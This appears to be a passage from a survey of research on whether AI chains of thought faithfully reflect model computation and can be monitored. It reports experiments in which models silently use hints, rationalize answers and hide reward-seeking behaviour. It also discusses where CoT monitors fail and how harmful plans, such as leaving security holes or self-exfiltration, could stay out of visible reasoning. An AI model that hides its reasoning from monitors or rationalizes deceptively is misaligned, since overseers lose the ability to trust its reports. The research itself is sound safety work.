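At the longest texts the models accept, this comes to 4,490 and 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 or 20 steps. Each step is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition, and it may take a great many of them to make up what a person would recognize as one step of reasoning.

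The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In a standard transformer, every token ends one unread stretch and begins another. Some experimental models feed the top layer's numbers back into the bottom layer without turning them into a token. If nobody can interpret those numbers, the unread stretch grows with every pass. Looped designs, which run the same layers repeatedly, can match a chain's serial steps without producing text, according to work covered in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). A model with a private memory that lasts from one query to the next has no fixed limit on its unread stretch, because it can keep working on what it stored earlier.

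A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measures it for a model that produces many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. The depth is 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can read the information carried from each pass to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed standard for this judgment. Developers can apply it before training, using the model's design, the training recipe and the deployment plan. Across models with published weights, opaque serial depth closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. Ordinary later training doesn't change it, so it is a stable number to report, but it reflects only how much room a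 model has for unread reasoning, not how well the model uses it. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

### From the theorems to real models

The theorems concern what happens as problems grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed number of layers and sees problems of limited size. With the five cups, a model with 60 layers that used two for each round of pairing could in principle follow 2³⁰ swaps without writing anything. That is more than a billion swaps, far more than anyone could fit into a prompt. If a real model needs to write out steps for a much shorter sequence, it is because the model hasn't learned the shortcut, not because of the theorems, and a later model might learn it.

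The argument is stronger for problems that seem to have no such shortcut, such as working out the output of a large circuit in which each gate needs the results of earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another that matters more for safety, planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve this in general, so a model should struggle to do much planning within one pass. But only measurements of what models can do without writing can show how long a plan has to be before a given model must write part of it down.

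The text a model needs to write to solve a problem also doesn't have to be readable. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the chain is a string of gate values, so an overseer without the circuit diagram would see only 0s and 1s. According to He and colleagues, none of their theorems requires a chain to be faithful or readable. Korbak and colleagues admit that a model could use ordinary words with private meanings. They expect current models to write intelligibly because those models first learned from human text. That expectation is based on training and doesn't follow from the argument about depth.

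Even a readable chain may leave out the part an overseer cares about. A model fixing a large program may need thousands of written steps to repair it, but could decide in a single pass to leave a security hole in it. Serial depth forces some of the work into the text, but it doesn't determine which part. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain could contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the passes. They think many of the most severe risks, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, would require long planning, which would be harder to keep out of the text. They leave open whether the worst harms always require it.

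The argument does not apply to easy problems. Recalling the sizes of two bands and comparing them takes little serial depth, and so do many judgments that overseers want to check, such as a hiring recommendation that the applicant's name may have influenced. The model may still write pages of reasoning on such questions, but its limited depth does not make the answer depend on that reasoning.

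## The view that written steps are an account produced beside the computation

Skeptics start with questions that a model can answer without writing out any steps. A language model has learned from many written arguments, so it can write a plausible one for almost any answer it has already reached, including a wrong one. An overseer who checked each step would learn that the argument is coherent, but not why the model gave that answer.

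This is hard to test because researchers can rarely say what caused an answer. They usually get around this by introducing a cause themselves, adding something to the prompt that shouldn't matter. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions the addition.

### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one version, they gave models a few solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter, and then asked a new question. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter, and that accuracy on a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern, and when the favored letter was wrong, they still wrote detailed reasoning to support it.

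Those models reasoned in writing only because they were prompted to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on two models trained to reason that way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, describes several kinds of hint. In one, the model read that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. In another, the answer appeared in what looked like data about the question. In a more worrying one, the model read that it had gained unauthorized access to a system, then was given the answer and left to decide whether to use it.

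When Claude used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized-access hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers suspected that the models had little need for their chains of thought on these questions. They trained Claude to rely more on its chain of thought by rewarding correct answers to hard math and coding problems. Claude began to mention hints more often, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

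In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the scenarios they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. In one example, a model is asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer and is given a hint that the answer is fish. It argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. This is the skeptics' best evidence from these experiments, because a model that picks the hinted wrong answer nearly every time is plainly using the hint.

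The 25% figure is less secure. In August 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, replied to this line of research in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, pointing out that a model may switch to the right answer without using a hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions with no hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, those 16 changes could have been mistaken for use of hints that the model didn't mention. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing, but they assumed that a model was equally likely to guess any option, whereas a model that has ruled out two of four options will guess right half the time.

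Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used only wrong hints, which makes lucky switches less of a problem, and tested 12 models with published weights. In 10,276 cases, the answer changed to match the hint. A judge model found that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size was a poor guide to its rate. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

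| What the hint told the model | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags on the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer came from unauthorized access to a database | 79.4% |

R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that R1 may have changed in the meantime, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge matters, since another automatic method gave 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases, so no single percentage describes how open a model is about what influences it. Even at 74.8%, R1 left out the hint about one time in four, and a reader of those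 chains would see no sign that anything was missing.

Young also ran a rougher test, searching for words associated with each hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 93% and zero. People who see only a model's final reply will miss most of what the reasoning text discloses.

### Solving one maze after writing out a search of another

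A model that leaves a hint out of its written steps may still use every step it does write. More radically, the steps might help even when they have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, where a program can check every step.

They used a standard search method called A*, which gives each cell n a score:

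f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the distance from the cell to the goal if there were no walls. The method keeps a list of cells it could explore and always takes the one with the lowest score. Its trace records each cell and its two distances when the cell joins the list and again when the search finishes with it.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from the solutions alone. Another learned to write the A* trace and then the solution. For a third, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its own solution but with the trace of a search through a different maze. They then tested all three on new mazes of the same kind:

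| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces and solutions | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on swapped traces did slightly better than the one trained on correct traces, though it never wrote a valid search of the maze it was solving. Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised its accuracy to 99.5%, but it still wrote no valid traces. Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone, with accuracy falling when a small share of the traces were swapped and recovering as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces need to be consistent, but not correct, to help.

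Correct traces were also weaker evidence of real searching than they seemed. In a separate run with graded difficulty, a model trained on correct traces solved 16.2% of the hardest mazes, and only about half of those solutions came with a valid trace.

Improved accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model uses its written steps the way a reader would. Researchers at DeepSeek had been struck by an "aha moment", when R1 wrote as if it had suddenly realized something. The maze results are a reason to be careful about treating such text as evidence of a real realization, since text can look like a search, and come with a large gain in accuracy, without being a search of the problem at hand.

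The maze results don't show that large models ignore what their chains mean. The maze models had about 380 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they had not been trained on ordinary language. The researchers also trained the third model to write irrelevant traces, while a reasoning model starts from human text in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion. A check on Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, gave largely consistent results, but Valmeekam and colleagues warn that its unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret. The answer to a maze is also a long list of moves that the model writes one at a time, so it may have done much of its step-by-step work while writing the answer.

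Even when a model depends on its chain, the chain may not mean what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation from one pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English.

### One line of text for many computations

Barez and colleagues argue that we should generally expect gaps between the text and the computation, because a transformer works in parallel while a chain of thought presents one step after another. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may at the same time recall the answer as a fact, recognize 24 from the eight times table and compute the division. If it then writes out a long division, it describes at most one of these routes to the answer. Some research on models' internal workings supports this view, though much of it was done on smaller models.

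"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" sets three conditions for a faithful chain: the steps must be sound, they must affect the answer, and they must include all the relevant causes. A chain that leaves out a hint the model used fails the third condition. A chain can also fail the first if the model corrects an error without saying so. For example, when calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, a model might write that the long side is 16 and then, a few lines later, add 13 to the other two sides. Its answer of 30 is right, but a reader who used the stated length of 16 would get 33.

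The mismatch matters because many people treat the chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and estimated that 244 presented the chains as a way to interpret the model. These included 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

Their last condition is hard to meet, since no short text could list everything that influenced an answer. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful chains from incomplete ones. Any account of a distributed computation has to leave things out. When they applied other measures to chains that had failed the hint test, many passed, and in some models more than half did. Barez and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying that a chain need not match the internal computation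 one to one.

Whether an omission is harmless depends on what the overseer is looking for. If a model recommends a treatment because the case resembles others from its training, but gives textbook reasons, a doctor can still use those reasons to check the recommendation. If a model rejects a job applicant because of her name but cites only her experience, the reasons it gives may all be true, but they won't show an overseer that it discriminated.

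The hiring example also shows that a model need not choose its answer before writing the steps. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that hidden information slightly biases each step. In an experiment with résumés, an applicant's ethnicity and gender changed how often a model wrote that the person was too senior for the role, and how often it then mentioned the value of seniority. Those sentences affected the final evaluation.

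In the same work, researchers tested this with a 14-billion-parameter version of R1. They took chains in which the model had followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it, copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue from there. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. So the written steps did influence the answer, and the hint had affected it through them. If the model had settled the answer in advance and the text had no effect on it, copying the text should have made little difference.

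When the researchers showed such chains to other models, even leading models often accepted the flawed reasoning, although they could easily answer the question on their own. These tests were informal, but they suggest that checking one step at a time is a poor way for an overseer to find a bias that makes each step only slightly more likely.

### Clues that take some working out

The hints in these experiments were easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" has nothing to work out, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. METR kept the basic design but made many of the hints harder to use. It also replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems whose answers were whole numbers, and included only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then gave the right number, it had almost certainly used the hint.

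One clue was a programmer's note that gave the expected answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. Another was an email exchange about a puzzle, in which someone said that adding 4 to the puzzle's solution would give the target answer. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model decoded it at most 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately.

METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The chain fails the strict test because it misreports where the numbers came from, but METR counts it as faithful in the relaxed sense because it shows every step of the calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps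 nor mentioned the clue.

METR then tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had used a clue, by giving OpenAI's o3 the math problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue. The monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used one. It did almost as well on clues that a model could read at a glance, which models often failed to mention. This is probably because the models could not solve these problems themselves, so the correct answer came at the end of a chain with no real solution, which looks suspicious. The multiple-choice questions on which monitors failed in the nudging experiment lacked this sign, because a model can argue plausibly for several of the options.

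The monitor also raised false alarms on 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If one run in a thousand involved misconduct, that rate would produce about 38 false alarms for each real case. The test was also artificial, because using a clue on request is not much like hiding a plan, and METR had to instruct the models forcefully to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

METR expects chains of thought to be unreliable for simple behavior, such as flattering the user, counting an applicant's sex against her, or acting slightly differently during a test. It expects them to reveal behavior that takes planning, such as building a hidden weakness into software. The skeptics' experiments test the first kind of behavior well but provide little evidence about the second. Anthropic had acknowledged that its questions did not require a chain of thought, and that a model might have to mention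 its real reasoning on harder ones.

More recent models show the same split. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly on questions they could answer correctly. Simple hints stated a wrong option outright, while complex hints gave a rule for working out an option. For example, one rule was to number the letters from A = 0 and take the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. That is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, or option C.

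Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them more often than it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was never more than 5 points. The models may have been less inclined to follow a hint that took effort, but when they did follow one, they generally wrote out the calculation. Some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the summary may omit a mention of the hint that was in the full text. The models sometimes rationalized openly. In one chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer was A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

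Most of the 11 models needed a chain of thought to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do it without one. Dhoot also found that models usually mentioned hints they could have used silently, hiding their use less than 30% of the time across all pairings of model and calculation type. Dhoot suspects that this habit comes from training and could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

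## The view that cutting thought into steps loses part of it

A system can work entirely through readable steps, with answers that depend on them, and still think less well than the process it replaced. Some problems may need a single mind to consider all the parts together, and some skills may be partly lost when put into words. People who hold this view draw on the experience of companies and engineering teams. Psychologists have tested a related idea on people who talk while they think, and AI researchers have borrowed their experiments.

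### What a divided problem leaves out

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote a deliberately one-sided attack on dividing problems among many workers, saying that his considered opinions were kinder. His main target was a tree of workers like the one Ought designed, which he called an infinite bureaucracy. Supporters had said that copies of one helpful worker would have no office politics. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that their organizations do badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one job ends and the next begins.

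Many of Wentworth's examples pair someone who needs something with someone who has the expertise to provide it. In one, a business owner has a rough idea of what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected that a business owner who was also a legal expert would write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same difference between product designers who could program and those who couldn't. He argued that companies would profit from closing this gap, but nobody has found a general way to do it. He also cited an experiment in which Ought had programmers solve puzzles in short relays, with poor results.

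As with the migraine study, every answer can be correct while something important is missing. For example, the owner may plan to sell her company in two years without realizing that this matters to the contract, and the lawyer has no reason to ask.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay had worked on hardware, where the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once somebody realized that the users needed something slightly different. The commenter thought that ten people could design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explained things to each other until they all understood much of the whole task, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. A worker who sees only the question about the laser doesn't know that there is an algorithm to change.

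Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that economists explain inefficient organizations by people's differing interests, which copies of one worker would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. In support, someone else described a group house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. Most of that negotiation became unnecessary once they agreed that each person could do as they wished, provided they estimated the risk they had taken and paid the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection.

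The housemates didn't know what their choices cost each other, and sharing goals doesn't solve that problem. But the story also supports the other side, because a single number replaced hours of discussion once somebody worked out which number to pass on. Rohin Shah made a related point about AI, that developers could work out a good way of cooperating once and give it to every copy of a model, while a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but added that if proposals depended on finding such a method, it should be central to them, and researchers should already be testing it on people.

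Critics of decomposition accept that some work divides well, such as work on a production line. But a general method for AI safety has to split each sub-problem into smaller ones, and a single sub-problem that cannot be split can spoil the final answer.

Wentworth also worried about which messages would reach the top of a very large tree. A worker near the bottom might ignore its assigned question and send up an urgent message for whoever asked the original question. If workers at each level pass on what they find most convincing, the top worker will receive the most persuasive messages, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if every worker was sincere.

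### Thinking aloud and explaining

A chain of thought keeps the whole problem in one context, so it avoids the losses that come from dividing work. It still turns the work into words, and psychologists have long asked whether this changes how people think. They needed to know before they could treat transcripts of people talking as evidence. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a model in which people who think aloud put into words what they are already attending to in short-term memory. They argued that such reports are data like any other, as long as researchers can explain how people produce them.

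Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, distinguish saying thoughts as they come to mind from describing or explaining them to somebody. A person multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These fragments make sense to anyone who knows that 6 × 24 is 144 and 30 × 24 is 720, but they aren't meant for a listener. To explain the calculation, the person would have to say that 36 is 30 plus 6 and why that helps. Ericsson and Simon argue that when people need to be understood, they turn to more orderly methods that are easier to communicate, which changes the sequence of their thoughts. Students in particular tend to explain themselves, so Ericsson and Simon recommend practice problems in which people learn just to say what comes to mind.

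Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 to test the distinction. According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found that people who only voiced their thoughts did as well as people who worked silently, while those who also had to provide something extra, such as an explanation, did better. The review adds that the effect of plain thinking aloud may depend on the task. In a later study, *Tell Us What You Really Think*, people who thought aloud while answering questions with a tempting wrong answer scored about the same as a control group.

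An unchanged score shows only that the two groups' answers are alike, which is a weaker equivalence than having the same sequence of thoughts. Ericsson and Simon say that researchers have found no change in the sequence of thoughts either, but this is harder to test because people who work silently leave no transcript to compare.

Explaining can also change what people choose. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler described how people who had to give reasons could shift from looking for the best option to looking for the one with the best reasons behind it. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery, then had some describe the robber while others listed U.S. states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup, an effect the researchers called verbal overshadowing.

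Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so many laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan fixed in advance. According to the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who described the robber right after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than the control group. The difference was 16% when they waited 20 minutes before describing him. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing and may be much smaller than the original figure.

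Verbal overshadowing is consistent with the findings on thinking aloud. A witness normally remembers a robber's face without having put it into words. The instruction to describe the face makes the witness find words for it, and those words capture less than the memory does.

### Letter strings, faces and license plates

AI researchers used these findings to look for tasks on which reasoning in words would make a model worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people and gave much larger versions to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. These models are now several generations old. The results for GPT-4o show the range:

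| Task | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a letter string fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% right | 64.4% right |
| Recognize a face among similar ones | 64.0% right | 51.2% right |
| Learn labels that have exceptions to a simple rule | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes |
| Notice that two statements contradict each other | 53.2% right | 93.9% right |
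| Match water levels in two tilted cups | 38% right | 40% right |
| Choose the best of four apartments, with a clear winner | 80% right | 87% right |

In the letter-string task, a model saw 15 strings that followed the same hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this even when they can't state the rules. Most models lost accuracy when they reasoned first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The largest reported drop, 36.3 percentage points, is less certain because it compares two models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasoned before answering, so the researchers compared its 57.7% accuracy with GPT-4o's 94% on the same problems.

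In the face task, all six models did worse with a chain of thought, by 2 to 14.4 points. The smallest drop could have been due to chance.

The task with exceptions shows most clearly how the method changed. A model guessed which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, learning the right answer after each guess. It repeated the list until it got every vehicle right, up to 15 times. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o usually had every label right by its second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it was still getting about eight out of ten after 15 passes, the score it would get by relying on the one feature. When told to match the license plates, models did as well with a chain of thought as without one. So they could use the better method while reasoning in words, but without that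 instruction they tended to look for a rule they could state.

The human parallel failed on the other three tasks. People without training in logic get worse at spotting a contradiction if they first explain how both statements could be true. Models are trained on a great deal of logic, and a chain of thought helped several of them a lot, though Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly did worse. With the tilted cups, people do better when they imagine the movement, but the models probably lacked that ability to begin with, and a chain of thought barely changed their scores. People choosing an apartment struggle to remember dozens of facts, but a model can reread them all, and most models did better with a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B, however, often failed to give any answer after deliberating.

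We can't tell from these tasks how often a chain of thought does harm, because Liu, Geng and colleagues chose tasks where they expected it to. The losses on those tasks were unusually large. The researchers drew 50 results at random from 378 earlier comparisons of answering with and without a chain of thought, and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average loss as their own tasks.

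### When the model already reasons

Newer models reason before answering by default, so telling them to do so has less effect. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times. For models without built-in reasoning, "think step by step" generally raised average scores, by as much as 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the number of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. Its written reasoning sometimes led it to a wrong answer on questions it had reliably answered correctly without reasoning first.

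For three reasoning models, the same words raised or lowered average scores by about 3% and made answers take 20% to 80% longer. This is weak evidence about the value of written steps, since these models reason before answering anyway.

Comparisons that vary how much a model reasons still find losses in accuracy. *BrainBench* (2026), which uses trick questions that need common sense, found that extended thinking helped a model see what a speaker meant but made it do worse on some questions about everyday physics, where its first answer was sometimes right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls.

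This pattern could arise because models write more on hard questions, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) gives a reason to think the reasoning itself may contribute. When models were asked what other people know or believe, limiting the length of their reasoning reduced the failures. The models also tended to start from the listed options and look for a justification for one of them, much as Wilson and Schooler's subjects looked for good reasons. They did better when they reasoned first and then matched their conclusion to an option.

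### The same model choosing differently

Slowing a model down can also change its decisions on questions that have no agreed right answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. The yes-or-no verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of this change is noise, because verdicts also varied in up to 7% of scenarios when the same setting was repeated.

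The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism. Those labels changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. For every model, they changed more often than the verdicts did, though they also varied more between repeats. Reasoning seems to have altered the stated justification more readily than the decision.

Turning on reasoning can move parts of one judgment in different directions. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had done something unhealthy, such as drinking heavily. Most people would give it to the other patient, while models tend to choose at random. For most of the model families tested, reasoning made models hold the patient more responsible, which brought them closer to people's ratings. Their allocations came no closer to people's and, if anything, moved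 further toward a random choice. An overseer who compared only the ratings would conclude that reasoning had made the models more like people.

Deliberation changes models' choices about honesty more consistently. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work, when the truth would cost you a raise. They measured the models' preferences either immediately or after up to 64 sentences of deliberation. Models favored honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately and more often when they deliberated. Longer deliberation generally strengthened the effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

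The arguments in the text don't fully explain the change. The researchers cut each chain off just before it revealed the decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the model went on to recommend honesty, but only 53% of the time when the model recommended deception, after nearly 1,000 words of reasoning. Many of the chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

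Yuan and colleagues suggest that dishonest answers are less stable. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding random noise to the model's internal numbers each reversed dishonest answers more often than honest ones. On this account, writing any long deliberation disturbs the computation enough to move it toward the more stable answer. The written steps would then help make the slow process differ from the fast one, but not by persuading the model in the way a reader would suppose.

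Reasoning changes decisions about whether to refuse a request less reliably. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that could look harmful, with 32 attempts at each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. No model improved on both kinds of request. With reasoning on, three models complied more often, including with harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

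They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers at the first token of its reasoning. It predicted the final decision with 76% to 88% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Some requests are obviously harmful, so an early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect on the decision, but it is consistent with the small number of changed decisions. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest Qwen-3 model riskier, mid-sized ones safer and the largest riskier.

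Comparisons like these may understate the difference, because turning reasoning off doesn't always stop it, so they may partly compare shorter reasoning with longer reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a math contest with reasoning off and 11,394 with it on. Its accuracy was 24% with reasoning off and 63% with it on.

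### Recording a process without changing it

When people are asked to say whatever comes to mind, what they say seems mostly to record their thinking. Asking them to describe, explain or justify their thinking changes it, which usually helps them solve problems but can make them worse at recognizing faces.

A language model reads back whatever it writes, so telling it to reason before answering can always affect the answer, even if it only writes down something it has already computed. This is not exactly like a person thinking aloud, because someone who says "carry the 2" already has the number in memory, and saying it adds little. The size of the effect depends on the task and on what the model would have done anyway. For example, "think step by step" has only a small effect on reasoning models. Splitting the question changes more, because each call lacks information that the model would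 have had in a single pass.

An explanation written after the answer can't change that answer. But if the request for it comes with the question, the model processes the request before answering, and this may affect the answer. Yuan and colleagues found that merely asking a model to reason could move it toward honesty before it had written any reasoning. To avoid this influence, an overseer has to ask for the explanation in a separate message after the model has answered. The model then writes the explanation in new forward passes, and nothing requires the explanation to match the computation that produced the answer.

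## How much models can solve without writing any steps

A model needs written steps only for problems it would get wrong without them. Researchers can identify these problems by making the model answer immediately. At the end of 2025, a leading model could solve, without written steps, about half of the contest problems that take a good student three or four minutes. Nine months later, another could solve about half of those that take roughly half an hour.

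### Taking the steps away

Suppose a bag holds red and blue marbles. If someone draws two without putting the first one back, the chance that both are red is 1/5, and the chance that both are blue is also 1/5. How many marbles are in the bag? A student might notice that there must be as many red marbles as blue ones, call that number r, and write

[r(r − 1)] / [2r(2r − 1)] = 1/5

This gives r = 3, so the bag holds six marbles. In a no-CoT test, the model has to answer "6" without writing any working.

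Where companies allow it, researchers write the start of the model's reply themselves, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did. Otherwise, they have to rely on instructions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of measurements from September 2026, tested OpenAI's Astra with instructions not to plan, check or reconsider, and to make the final answer the first token of its reply. Astra followed them almost perfectly and used no hidden reasoning tokens.

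The length of the answer also matters, because a model writing a computer program can read back each line before it starts the next, even with no chain of thought. The Astra measurements therefore separate 31 sets of questions with short answers from six that need longer ones.

The simplest use of such a test is to compare a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Written steps helped a lot with math and logic but little with anything else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, models did almost equally well with or without written steps unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Much of the gain came from carrying out calculations, and models did better still when a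 separate program did the calculations.

This is roughly what the argument from serial depth predicts, since calculations tend to have many steps that depend on earlier ones and most exam questions don't. It also means models already didn't need to write out steps for most exam questions in 2024. The models in that study are now old, and the math they needed to write out was often easy by current standards.

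### Turning success rates into minutes

Accuracy depends on how hard the problems are, so scores from different tests are difficult to compare. A no-CoT time horizon is meant to solve this by measuring difficulty in human time. It is the time a skilled person needs for problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving without written reasoning. METR developed the method to measure the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and other researchers have applied it to models that have to answer immediately.

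They start with a set of problems and a human solving time for each. After running the model on all of them, they fit a curve to its successes and failures. A common choice gives the chance of success on a problem that takes a person t minutes as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, so the chance of success is one half whatever the value of b.

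Suppose a model tries 100 problems of each of five lengths:

| Human solving time | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80 |
| 2 minutes | 67 |
| 4 minutes | 50 |
| 8 minutes | 33 |
| 16 minutes | 20 |

A curve with h = 4 and b = 1 fits these results, so the model's horizon is four minutes. The model still solves 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of 16-minute problems on this curve. It fails on 20% of one-minute problems, so someone who wanted 80% reliability would put the horizon at one minute.

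Real results are never this tidy, so software searches for the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. This works well as long as the model fails often enough on the longer problems. Suppose a stronger model solves 90 of the one-minute problems and 80 of the 16-minute ones, and the researchers have nothing longer to give it. The curve through those two results falls to 50% at about 30 hours. If the model had solved 88 of the short problems instead of 90, the curve would be flatter and the horizon would be about 150 hours, so neither estimate is reliable.

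### From three and a half minutes to forty

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics without writing any steps. Greenblatt also found that this horizon had been doubling about every nine months for leading models.
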